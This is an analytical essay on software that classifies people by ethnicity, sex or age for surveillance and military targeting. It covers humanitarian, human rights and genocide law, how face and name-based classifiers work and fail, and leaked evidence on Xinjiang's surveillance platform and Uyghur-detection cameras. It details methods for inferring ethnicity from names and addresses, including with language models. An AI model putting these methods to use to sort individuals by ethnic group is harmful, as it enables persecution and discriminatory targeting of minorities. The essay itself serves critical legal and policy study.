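# Demographic classification in automated targeting and surveillance under international humanitarian law and genocide law

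## What demographic classification is, and when each body of law applies

Demographic classification is the use of software to assign a person to a group, such as an ethnicity, a sex or an age band. The software may work from a face, a name, a voice, phone records or past movements. Police and security agencies can use the result to choose whom to watch, stop or detain, and armed forces can use it to help decide whom to attack. The law on these uses comes mainly from international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict; human rights law; and the Genocide Convention of 1948, which covers acts intended to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnical, racial or religious group.

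The subject raises three questions. What does the public evidence show states have done with these systems, as opposed to what vendors advertise or critics fear? What does existing law forbid? Could restrictions work, whether engineers build them into the software or governments impose them on the companies that sell it? All three are easy to get wrong because people use phrases like "facial recognition" for operations that measure different things and fail in different ways.

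### Four operations at one checkpoint

Suppose an army runs a checkpoint on a road between two towns. (The example and its numbers are invented.) A man stops his car, hands a soldier an identity card and looks into a camera.

The software first checks that he is the person on the card, a step called verification. It turns the live photograph and the card's photograph each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a face. It then compares the two lists and, because they are close enough, shows a match on the screen.

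Next the software compares the same embedding with those of 40,000 people on a wanted list. None is close enough to be a match. Specialists usually call this kind of search identification.

A separate model then performs demographic classification. It takes the photograph and the surname and birthplace on the card, and returns the label "ethnic group B" with a score of 0.83. It needs no database of known people, and its output does not identify the man.

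Last, the system looks up his phone number and weighs whom he has called, where the phone has been and how often he has changed handsets. It scores his resemblance to known fighters at 64 out of 100. The commander has ordered soldiers to hold anyone who scores 60 or more, so the soldier holds him.

The man was who he claimed to be and was on no list. He was detained because of a suspicion score, and the ethnic label may have contributed to it. A designer can use the label as a direct input to the score. A designer who leaves it out may still include the man's home district, which can act as a proxy, a feature that indicates group membership without recording it explicitly.

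Strictly speaking, facial recognition covers only verification and search, which the military lawyer Zwanenburg (2026), in *Legal Issues Arising from the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics*, describes as one-to-one and one-to-many comparison. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the US standards agency NIST, explain that classification works differently, because engineers build a face classifier around categories they have fixed in advance, whereas a recognition model has no information about any particular person built in. They also complained that critics kept citing two studies of gender classifiers, which did badly on black women, as evidence against face recognition, although neither study had tested it. Likewise, a company's excellent record at matching faces is no evidence that its ethnicity labels are right.

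The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes between verification, identification and "biometric categorisation" in its definitions (European Commission, *Article 3*). The preamble's examples of categories include sex, age, language, religion and membership of a national minority (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 16*). But the Act's term covers only sorting that relies on biometric data, so it excludes software that guesses ethnicity from a surname alone, even though such software serves the same purpose at a checkpoint.

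### Scores, thresholds and errors

Each operation produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. A false positive is a yes that should have been a no, and a false negative is a no that should have been a yes.

| Operation | Question | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is he the person on the card? | An impostor gets through | The soldier turns away the card's real owner |
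| Search | Is he on the wanted list? | The soldier detains him as someone else | A wanted man drives on |
| Demographic classification | Does he belong to group B? | An outsider gets the label | A member of the group does not |
| Suspicion scoring | Is he a fighter? | The soldier detains a civilian | A fighter drives on |

Raising a threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. No threshold eliminates both unless the scores perfectly separate people who belong to the category from people who don't, so the choice depends on which error the operator considers worse. NIST's Grother (2026) writes in *Face Recognition* that the system owner sets the threshold to implement a policy.

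The scores are easy to misread because they are not probabilities and each vendor uses its own scale. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2025 algorithm gave a score of 0.4118, which was a strong match, while a 2014 algorithm gave a higher score of 0.562 but failed to match them. To interpret a score, an operator needs to know how often pairs of different people reach it, and cannot learn that from seeing only "0.83" or "64 out of 100" on a screen.

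The chance of a false match also rises with the number of comparisons. Suppose two different people's faces score above the threshold once in 100,000 times. Verification makes one comparison, so a random impostor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through. The search at the checkpoint makes 40,000 comparisons. If they are independent, the chance of at least one false match for a man who is on no list is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^40,000, or about 33%. A threshold that is strict enough for checking cards can therefore produce far too many false matches when used to search a watchlist.

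Some operators set no threshold. In what NIST calls investigation, the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the 50 nearest faces, and a person picks among them. A search for someone who is not in the database still returns 50 candidates, so its false positive rate is 100% by design and only the reviewer can reject the false matches. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people do this poorly and with varying accuracy, even without time pressure.

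Most biometric systems apply one threshold to everybody, but the same threshold can produce very different error rates in different groups. Grother found that, among men aged 20 to 35, one recent algorithm falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of different men born in Poland and about one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. Ghanaian men would therefore be falsely matched about fifteen times as often, even though the system uses no ethnic category. This roughly fits the definition of bias in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on race, gender or class. Deliberately sorting people by group is a separate problem, because a classifier that labelled every member of a group correctly would have no skew in its performance but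 would be more useful to a persecutor than a faulty one.

Face matching has become very accurate. According to Grother, a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the new one is unaltered and of fair quality, except in cases such as twins or disguise. This does not justify the same confidence in the checkpoint's other two operations. Testers can establish whether two photographs show the same man, but they cannot check whether software has correctly classified him as a member of an armed group when membership is unknown, disputed or secret, as it often is. The benchmarks Grother lists cover age estimation but not ethnicity or suspected allegiance.

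### Software that advises and weapons that select

The checkpoint system is a decision-support system because it makes recommendations and a soldier formally decides. An autonomous weapon doesn't need that decision. The US Defense Department defines it as a system that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari, 2026). The same classifier, unchanged, would become part of an autonomous weapon if its suspicion score were connected to a gun that fired on anyone scoring above 60.

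Autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. Landmines fit the definition, and so does the Phalanx, a ship's gun in service since 1980 that detects, tracks and fires on incoming threats without operator input. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and interprets IHL, reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons other than mines against missiles, radars and warships. They mostly use them where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene.

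In most documented cases where software helps to select people, it is a decision-support system. In the SIPRI study *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) trace recent interest in these tools to their reported use by Israel in Gaza and by both sides in the Russia–Ukraine war. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing target lists, carrying out the attack and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the third phase, while decision-support systems can work in several. Sorting people matters most when target lists are being developed. Other military uses of facial recognition have little to do with selecting targets. *The use of facial recognition for targeting under international law* mentions identifying hostages in Gaza, and the dead and prisoners of war in Ukraine, all of which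 are searches for a known identity.

An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can attack at once, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same error causes harm only if a person acts on its output. How much protection this step gives depends on what that person does. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's output, can turn the person into a passive approver. For example, a soldier can add little judgement with ten seconds to decide, no access to the phone records and an order to hold everyone who scores above 60.

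The human step still matters a great deal in law. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, ICRC lawyers wrote that the people using a system, not the system itself, must comply with the law and remain accountable for the attacks they decide on. The distinction also affects diplomacy. The ICRC wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people, but its 2026 paper expressly leaves out decision-support systems, so a ban on those terms would not cover the kind of system that appears in most of the evidence.

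### Which law applies when

No treaty deals specifically with military biometrics or military AI, as Zwanenburg notes, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. General rules therefore govern these technologies, and those rules differ in scope.

IHL applies only in armed conflict and occupation, and even then it does not cover everything soldiers do. Troops who help the police with ordinary crime during a war act under human rights law instead if that work has no link to the fighting. The link can be looser for people in an occupying power's hands. Zwanenburg considers it arguable that IHL governs an occupier's systematic collection of facial images even if the collection is not linked to the fighting, because the conflict affects the people whose images are collected.

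Human rights law applies in war as well as in peace, as most lawyers now accept. In its advisory opinion of July 2024 on the occupied Palestinian territory, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, recalled that the protection of human rights conventions "does not cease in case of armed conflict or of occupation". Where a human rights rule and an IHL rule truly conflict, the more specific IHL rule may prevail. It is harder to settle when human rights law applies to a state's operations abroad. States are widely considered to owe human rights duties to people, and in areas, under their effective control. The UN Human Rights Committee goes further and asks whether the state's conduct has a direct and foreseeable effect on someone's rights, which could cover a person whom a drone operator watches from another continent.

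Article I of the Genocide Convention covers genocide in peace and in war, so the Convention applies whether or not there is an armed conflict. It protects only national, ethnical, racial and religious groups, so sorting people by sex or age alone does not pick out a protected group. The ICJ applied the Convention on 19 November 2026, when it held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a minority in the country's west, in a military operation in 2017. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that this was the court's first ruling that a state had committed genocide, and that the judges rejected Myanmar's defence that it was fighting insurgents.

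That case was about the responsibility of a state, not the criminal liability of individuals, as the UN's investigators for Myanmar (IIMM) explain in *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ* (2026). International criminal law covers individual liability, and courts such as the International Criminal Court apply it to commanders, officials and, in principle, the people who supply them. Crimes against humanity and genocide can be committed in peacetime, but war crimes require an armed conflict.

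### One classifier in Xinjiang, the West Bank and Gaza

Take the checkpoint's software, ethnic label and suspicion score together, and install it in three places.

In Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where the authorities keep the mostly Muslim Uyghurs under dense surveillance, there is no armed conflict or occupation in the legal sense, so IHL and its rules on military targets do not apply. Human rights law does apply, although China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights. China is a party to the convention against racial discrimination and to the Genocide Convention. Its reservation to the Genocide Convention keeps disputes under that treaty from going to the ICJ, so no state could bring a case against China like the one against Myanmar without China's consent.

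Israel has occupied the West Bank since 1967, and Zwanenburg cites reports that it uses biometrics extensively in the occupied territories. The law of occupation, a branch of IHL, and human rights law both protect the Palestinians whom such a system would scan. Israel has long denied that its human rights treaties bind it there, but the ICJ disagrees. Most of what happens at a West Bank checkpoint resembles policing more than combat, so the legal argument over the classifier would mostly concern privacy, liberty and equal treatment. The rules on attacks would apply only if the army used the output to choose whom to strike.

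That use is the central concern in Gaza, in the fighting that began in October 2023. A score that would lead to detention in Xinjiang could put a person on a target list in Gaza. The IHL rules on attack apply in full, starting with distinction, the duty to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Human rights law still applies, though lawyers would interpret the right to life in light of those rules. The Genocide Convention applies as well, and Israel, unlike China, joined it without a reservation on the court's jurisdiction. South Africa has brought a case against Israel, accusing it of genocide in Gaza. Israel denies the accusation, and according to ABC News a judgment is years away.

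## How software infers ethnicity, sex and age

The checkpoint software used the driver's photograph, surname and birthplace to label him "ethnic group B", with a score of 0.83. Analysing faces and analysing names require different methods, which produce different errors. Software can also assign the same label using speech, writing or an official register.

### From a photograph to a label

The software first detects the face in the picture and draws a box around it. It then aligns the face by rotating and resizing it so that the eyes and mouth fall in about the same place every time. A neural network turns the aligned face into an embedding. Grother describes the same steps for face recognition, and both kinds of system can share them.

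The difference comes after the embedding. A recognition system compares it with other embeddings. A classifier passes it to a classification layer, which has a set of weights for each category. The layer multiplies every number in the embedding by the matching weight and adds up the results, which gives one raw score per category. A formula called softmax then converts the raw scores, z, into positive numbers that add up to one:

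p(category k) = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …)

If the raw scores are 0.2 for group A, 2.4 for group B and 0 for group C, the outputs are 0.09, 0.83 and 0.08. The software either always reports the largest output or reports it only if it passes a threshold.

Engineers call these outputs class probabilities, but a score of 0.83 means the label is right 83% of the time only if somebody has checked this on people like those at the checkpoint. The outputs must add up to one, so the software will still label a man from group D, which the designers left out, as A, B or C, possibly with a high score.

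The weights come from training on faces that already have labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a typical method. The researchers added a new classification layer to an existing image model, trained only that layer during the first pass through the data, and then adjusted the rest of the model too. The resulting model matched the labels on 87.3% of 20,000 test images. The researchers had left images labelled "disagreement" out of the training, so the model learned from the easier cases.

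Developers may not need to build an image model specifically to infer ethnicity. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) reports results from small classifiers trained on the embeddings of general vision-language models, which people mostly use to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The best combination of model and classifier reached 95.84% on four ethnic categories, and nobody in the test photographs had appeared in the training ones. The embeddings already contained information about ethnicity, although nobody had built the models to extract it.

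### Where the labels come from

A person's ethnicity, unlike their identity, has no single right answer, because it depends on descent, language, religion, how people describe themselves and how neighbours and officials class them. These criteria can conflict or change, and may not be visible in a person's face. A training label therefore records somebody's judgement, and "87% accurate" means the software's output matched that judgement 87% of the time.

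Race labels may come from onlookers, as in FairFace, a widely used set of face photographs labelled by how people look to others. They may also come from the people themselves, as when American voters state their race on a registration form, or from officials.

NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity in its face recognition tests. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives Nigeria as an example of how coarse this is, since the largest group there, the Hausa, makes up about 30% of the population and the Yoruba and Igbo about 15% each. Country of birth also doesn't distinguish Rohingya from other people born in Myanmar, yet many conflicts are between ethnic groups within one country. Common face benchmarks use a handful of broad categories, so a good score on them is no evidence that software can tell Rohingya faces from those of their neighbours.

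There is also some evidence that appearance alone limits how accurately ethnicity can be inferred. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used a race classifier to audit image generators and asked 19 people to classify faces by race as well. The raters correctly identified White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Those three groups' embeddings also overlapped more. The researchers concluded that the difficulty came from judging by appearance alone, not from their particular classifier. The sample of raters was small, but the result is to be expected if the categories are partly social.

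### How well face classifiers do

Software can have high overall accuracy and still misclassify most faces in one category. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) describes a classifier that was 81.5% accurate overall on UTKFace, a public collection of labelled faces. It correctly classified 94.7% of Black faces and 90.4% of White faces, but only 13.6% of those in the category "Other". About 27% of the faces it labelled Black belonged to another category.

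That test used photographs from the same collection as the training data. Accuracy on photographs from other collections is a better guide to how a classifier will perform in the field. Wei and colleagues report that the FairFace classifier was 90% accurate for race on the Chicago Face Database, a set of standardised portraits. Because it did much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the rest, they merged those two groups with Middle Eastern faces into "Others" for their audit. An army looking for one of these groups can't merge them. Portraits are also far easier to classify than pictures from a roadside camera at dusk.

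General vision-language models can infer these traits without extra training, since a user need only show one a face and ask. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) tested such models on FairFace photographs. All of them struggled with Latino and Southeast Asian faces, and some had close to 0% accuracy on under-represented groups. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) compared four models on skin tone. Google's Gemini was right for 78% to 97% of people in every band of a six-type scale, while three open-weight models managed 0% to 5% on the two darkest types. One of the three, Qwen, barely distinguished between skin tones and put 96% of all people in the third type.

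Sex is much easier to classify. The same four models scored between 95% and 99% on labels that allowed only two answers. Age is harder, even though it has a true answer in a way that ethnicity does not. An estimate counted as correct if it fell within five years of the person's age. By that measure, the open-weight models were right for only 8% to 32% of people over 70, and Gemini was right for 40% to 66% of people, depending on the age group.

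Purpose-built age software does better, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and gaps between groups are falling among the newest algorithms NIST has tested. In a test modelled on shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification, the best algorithm had a false positive rate of about 1.7%. That test leaves a seven-year margin above the legal age of 18, but an army sorting out men of fighting age would need software to separate boys of 17 from men of 18. Wei and colleagues found that FairFace's age estimates were right 86% of the time on one set of adult faces and less often on two sets that included children and adolescents. Most of its errors put people in the next age band, which at this boundary means mistaking a teenager for an adult.

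### Names and places

No photograph is necessary if the system has a name and an address. The standard American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers and regulators use to look for discrimination in lending, health care and voting when records leave out race. It combines two pieces of evidence with Bayes' rule:

P(group | name, place) ∝ P(group | name) × P(place | group)

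The first term on the right is the share of people with that name who belong to the group. The second is the share of the group's members who live in that place. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the software calculates the right-hand side for each group, then divides each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

In an invented country with two groups, A and B, 70% of people with a certain surname belong to A and 30% to B. A man with this surname lives in a district that is home to 10% of all members of A and 2% of all members of B.

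- Group A: 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.070
- Group B: 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006

Adding the address to the name raises the probability that he belongs to A from 70% to 0.070 / (0.070 + 0.006), or about 92%.

If he moves to a district that is home to 1% of A and 10% of B, the products become 0.007 and 0.030. The probability that he belongs to A drops to about 19%, although only his address has changed. People who live among another group are therefore the most likely to be mislabelled. In practice, BISG most often misclassifies members of minorities as white when they live in wealthy, educated neighbourhoods, according to research cited in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (Dasanaike, 2026).

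The formula also assumes that, within a group, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. This assumption can fail. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives the example of two American counties, one where Hispanic residents mostly have surnames of Mexican origin and another where they mostly have Cuban ones.

Statisticians can tolerate a fair amount of error because they need totals, not individual labels. Chasalow and colleagues estimated the racial make-up of Florida's voters in two ways. Assigning each voter to the most likely race overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points. Adding up the probabilities, so that the man in our example would count as 0.92 of a member of A, produced an error of only 1.4 points. A soldier at a checkpoint can't use the second method because he has to treat the man as either a member of A or not. The method's good record in research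 on discrimination therefore doesn't carry over to decisions about individuals.

For a long time the method was also largely limited to the United States, because it requires a table showing how common each name is in each group. The US Census Bureau publishes one, but only for names that occur at least 100 times and for a few broad racial categories. Most countries publish no such table. Two methods from 2026 do not need one.

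Chasalow and colleagues start with a short list of typical names for each group, which a language model can write. They turn every name in the population into an embedding, so that names of similar form or origin lie close together, and train a model to estimate how likely each name is to be on each list. They then group names with similar estimates into clusters. They compare how common each cluster is in each district with how many members of each group live there, to estimate how common the cluster is within each group. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a person with a name in that cluster belongs to each group. The comparison with districts is essential because the lists alone can mislead. Their list of Asian surnames included "Lee", but most Florida voters named Lee are white or Black, so using the list alone would mislabel most of them. With the correction, the method gave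 accurate probabilities on American voter files and on Lebanon's voter register, which records religious sect.

Dasanaike's own method, which is even simpler, was to give general language models a name, a location and a list of categories, and ask them to choose one category. In a sample of 10,000 Florida voters, with equal numbers from four racial categories, Google's Gemini 3 Flash matched the voter's self-reported race 83.8% of the time, compared with 68.2% for BISG. The gap was widest for Black voters, of whom Gemini correctly identified 82% and BISG 49%, probably because first names carry information that surnames lack. The table gives Gemini's results on this and three other samples, each with equal numbers from every category.

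| Sample | Categories | Overall accuracy | Best category | Worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida voters | 4 races | 83.8% | Hispanic, 92.3% | Asian, 72.8% |
| Lebanese voters | 7 religious sects | 64.3% | Armenian Orthodox, 97.4% | Roman Catholic, 12.2% |
| Landowners in Bihar, India | 4 caste categories | 74.0% | Scheduled Castes, 97.3% | Scheduled Tribes, 58.7% |
| Village heads in Rajasthan, India | 4 caste categories | 57.0% | Scheduled Tribes, 72.0% | Scheduled Castes, 48.0% |

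Random guessing among seven sects would be right about 14% of the time, so the model was no use for identifying Lebanon's Roman Catholics, whose names may overlap with those of other Christians. It identified Armenians almost perfectly. The Indian results show a similar difference between states. In Bihar, many people from the Scheduled Castes (the groups formerly called untouchable) have surnames that identify their caste, while names in the Rajasthan sample lacked consistent markers. Gemini 3 Flash is no longer a leading model, and newer ones may do better where names indicate the group, but they won't help much where two groups share the same names.

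Names may be more useful than faces. Dasanaike reached 90.4% accuracy on 1,000 American local officials using only their names and cities, slightly above the 88.8% earlier researchers reported for a method combining names with photographs. The model's training text may include some of these officials, which would inflate the result. He also found that small models trained on a large model's answers beat BISG and run free on a user's own computer. Someone could therefore sort a population by name without the continuing cooperation of an AI company.

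### Speech, writing and registers

A speech classifier has much the same design as a face classifier. The software cuts a recording into short stretches, a network turns the sound into an embedding, and a classification layer trained on labelled recordings returns a dialect or a region. For written messages, the software uses the script, spelling and choice of words. Both methods measure how a person speaks or writes, and ethnicity is then inferred from the result. That inference can be wrong. Neighbours from different groups may speak alike because people pick up the accent of the place where they grew up, and many people switch between two dialects.

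Where a register already lists a person's group, software can look it up instead of inferring it. Lebanon's voter rolls list sect, and the Bihar land records list caste next to the owner's name. The software only has to find the right person in the register. It could get a name from a face search and look it up, which would classify people by ethnicity without an ethnicity classifier. Its errors would come mainly from false matches, but also from out-of-date entries.

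### When face recognition errors differ by group

A demographic classifier can put a person in the wrong group, while face recognition can mistake him for someone else. The second error can happen far more often to members of one group than of another. *Gender Shades*, an influential 2018 study, is evidence only of the first error. It tested software that guesses a person's sex and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

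The best evidence on recognition itself comes from NIST, which tests algorithms submitted by companies, using photographs the companies have never seen. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* analyses NIST's one-to-one results as of March 2025. The top performer falsely matched pairs of East European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000 comparisons, and pairs of West African women over 65 about once in 50, a 358-fold difference. This is an extreme case, taken from many small subgroups. On average across the ten best algorithms, which is a more reliable measure, the false match rate was about 23 times higher for West Africans than for East Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. Differences in false negatives were much smaller.

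The ratios call for some caution. Cameras and lighting vary between countries, and if a visa office has filed one person's photograph under two names, a correct match will look like a false one. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the federation that in practice the company sees a difference of only about 1.5 times between racial groups. That figure is unpublished and comes from someone with a commercial interest, but there is no good public data from real operations to check it against. The photographs in NIST's test are also better than most surveillance images, and the federation notes some evidence that gaps widen as the task gets harder.

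False negatives and false positives have different causes. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes many false negatives to bad photography, such as under-exposed pictures of dark-skinned people or cameras not adjusted for very tall people. Better cameras would reduce these errors. False positives occur even with flawless pictures, because an algorithm can give systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of faces from one group, for instance when its training data contained too few faces from that group.

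When software searches a database, the risk of a false match also depends on who is in the database. NIST (2022) gives a formula for the chance that a person who isn't in the database will match someone who is. When false matches are rare, this is roughly the number of people from each group in the database multiplied by the person's false match rate with that group, added up over all groups. In an invented example, a watchlist has 9,000 people from group B and 1,000 from group A. Comparisons between two members of B produce a false match once in 100,000 times, comparisons between two members of A once in a million, and matches across groups are rare enough to ignore. An innocent member of B then has about a 9% chance of a false match, and an innocent member of A about 0.1%. The algorithm accounts for a tenfold difference, and the make-up of the list for a further ninefold one. If an occupying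 army's watchlist consisted almost entirely of one ethnic group, innocent members of that group would therefore face a higher risk even if the algorithm had the same false match rate within every group. The formula doesn't fit every search algorithm, because some don't work as a series of separate comparisons.

NIST's search tests, last updated in December 2025, show that the gap in false positive rates between groups depends heavily on which product a buyer chooses. With one algorithm, the rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. With another, no group's rate was more than about three times that of East European women. East Asian women's rate was pushed up partly because they were the largest group in the database, but both algorithms searched the same database. In Grother's June 2026 results, one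 algorithm falsely matched East Asian women in about one search in 16.

An algorithm's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how evenly it performs across groups. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested whether eight general models that handle both text and images could tell if two photographs showed the same person. On one of its two datasets, the most accurate model also had the largest gap between ethnic groups.

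## Ethnic classification in state surveillance

Laboratory tests show what classifiers can do, but not which governments use them or for what. The fullest evidence of government use comes from China, but discussions of it often treat two technologies as one. The first is a police platform in Xinjiang that flags people for officials to investigate, mostly on grounds that are not explicitly ethnic. The second is camera software that labels faces as Uyghur, and much of the evidence for it comes from other parts of China.

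### The Xinjiang platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), built by the state-owned military contractor CETC, gathers data about Xinjiang's residents and sends officials the names of people to check. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reconstructs how the platform works from a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with it. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered the November 2017 version of the app and recreated many of its screens from the source code.

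Officials enter some of the data, which they gather on home visits, in the street and in detention camps. The app has fields for height, blood type, religion, car and bank account. Machines supply the rest. Checkpoints scan identity cards and faces, and some covertly record the identifiers of passing phones. Petrol stations log who fills which car, and the platform also appears to receive electricity readings and parcel details. The platform links all this to the person's national identity number.

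The platform gives officials tasks, not ethnic labels. If the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, for example, an official receives an alert, asks why, picks a reason such as "borrowed" from a menu and records whether the police should look further. Much of the platform seems to run on simple rules like this. An American intelligence contractor quoted by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) calls it a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgement, but the rules visible in the app need no machine learning. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may be more sophisticated.

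The app lists 36 types of people who call for special attention. Several concern religion, such as unofficial imams, people who went on pilgrimage to Mecca without permission, and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Others could apply to anybody: using too much electricity, giving up a smartphone, seldom using the front door. Human Rights Watch found that most of the criteria were neutral as to ethnicity and religion. (It later corrected a separate statement in the report, that the app used face recognition from the Chinese company Megvii.)

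At checkpoints, an alert can carry an instruction to collect information from a person, hold him for questioning or arrest him at once. A man called Alim in the report moved freely for a week after his release from a police detention centre, until an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Police told him to avoid public places.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017), a leaked internal Communist Party briefing, reports that the platform sent local authorities in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" between 19 and 25 June 2017.

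| What officials did | People | Share of those named |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |

About 400 people are missing from this breakdown. "Education and training" meant the camps, so in one week almost two-thirds of the people the platform named ended up in a camp. Some of the others had moved away, and some names belonged to dead people whose documents were still in use. The briefing also describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle".

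ICIJ obtained the briefing as part of the China Cables leak. A specialist in classified Chinese documents told ICIJ that the files matched every official template he had seen. China's embassy in London called the files "pure fabrication and fake news" and described the camps as vocational training centres for preventing terrorism.

A second leak gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from part of Aksu prefecture, dated late 2018. The platform had flagged one woman on the list, "Ms. T", for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. The researchers rang the number and reached her sister. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on the list as close relatives, and 14 of its 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to WeChat accounts, most of which appeared to belong to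 Uyghurs from Aksu. For about 10% of the detainees the stated reason was terrorism or extremism, but the list contains no allegation that any of them had committed, plotted or supported violence. Four in five of this group were detained because of something a relative or other contact had done.

The platform supplied names, but the campaign's leaders decided how many people to detain, and officials had some discretion over whom. An official who worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch in 2019 that arrest quotas had led his colleagues to pick up drunkards, lazy people and people who argued with neighbours. Later, tired of the work, they asked flagged villagers leading questions ("You didn't go anywhere?") and recorded that all was well. The same alert could therefore lead to detention in a camp in 2017 but only a cursory interview in 2019.

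### Where ethnicity entered the system

About 80% of residents in the area the Aksu list came from are Uyghur, yet Human Rights Watch is confident that every person on the list is Uyghur. If detention had been unrelated to ethnicity, roughly 400 of the 2,000 people listed should have belonged to other groups, and chance cannot explain a gap that large. Even if most of the criteria were neutral, selection by ethnicity could have happened in the platform's rules, in the collection of data or in officials' decisions about whom to detain.

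Some evidence supports the second of these explanations. The New York Times found that security personnel in Xinjiang compelled ethnic minorities to submit to monitoring while generally ignoring the Han Chinese, who made up 36% of the population. A rule about foreign phone calls will mostly catch Uyghurs if officials mostly examine Uyghurs' phones. Human Rights Watch, by contrast, concluded from the app and local government statements that the platform collected data on everyone. Both findings can be true, since a system can track every car and phone while officials search only some people's homes.

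*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, reports that administrators in Xinjiang graded people as high, medium or low risk, often with scores out of 100. They deducted points for being Uyghur itself, as well as for growing a beard or being aged 15 to 55. The investigation drew on leaked emails and a database from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company. According to The Independent, reporters checked the material by searching its phone numbers and comparing it with public records.

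Ethnicity was an input to these scores. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so artificial intelligence was not needed to determine it. The Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance to prevent terrorism and crime. It also said that it does not target any particular ethnicity, which the deduction for being Uyghur contradicts.

Most of this evidence dates from 2016 to 2019, and the platform may have changed or spread since. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC built a system of the same name in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, the region with China's highest concentration of Hui, another Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch could not establish how officials there use it.

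### Cameras that label faces as Uyghur

A classifier can assign an ethnicity to people whom street cameras record without an identity card check. Police can then search stored footage for everyone labelled "Uyghur", or have the system alert them whenever it gives a face that label.

The main source is IPVM, an American research and media organisation that covers the surveillance industry. Its government director summarised the findings for the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China* (Healy, 2021). The report estimates that collecting and labelling the thousands of Uyghur faces needed to train ethnicity detection software takes thousands of hours. General-purpose image models have since reduced the engineering work, but somebody still has to decide to teach the software to classify people as Uyghur.

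Patents are the weakest evidence that companies built ethnic classification systems, because firms patent many things they never build. Huawei and the Chinese Academy of Sciences applied in 2018 to patent a system for sorting passers-by into Han and Uyghur. A 2019 patent from SenseTime, a large face recognition company, gives the example of searching for "a middle-aged Uyghur man with sunglasses and a beard".

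Product documents are better evidence, since companies write them for customers. Healy cites a December 2019 document in which Dahua, the world's second-largest maker of surveillance equipment, offered police "real-time Uyghur warnings". In a guide for programmers, Alibaba's cloud business listed "Is [the face] Uyghur?" among the attributes its software could detect, apparently for moderating online content. Kingsoft published a sample result in which its software gave a face a 48.7% confidence score for being Uyghur.

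IPVM also found a web page on which Hikvision, the largest manufacturer, claimed that one of its cameras could distinguish Uyghurs from Han with at least 90% accuracy. Hikvision gave the same figure for beards and glasses, which are far easier to detect, so it seems more like a marketing claim than a test result. A draft police guideline from 2017 required only 70%, according to IPVM. In cities where very few residents are Uyghur, software this inaccurate would produce mostly false alarms.

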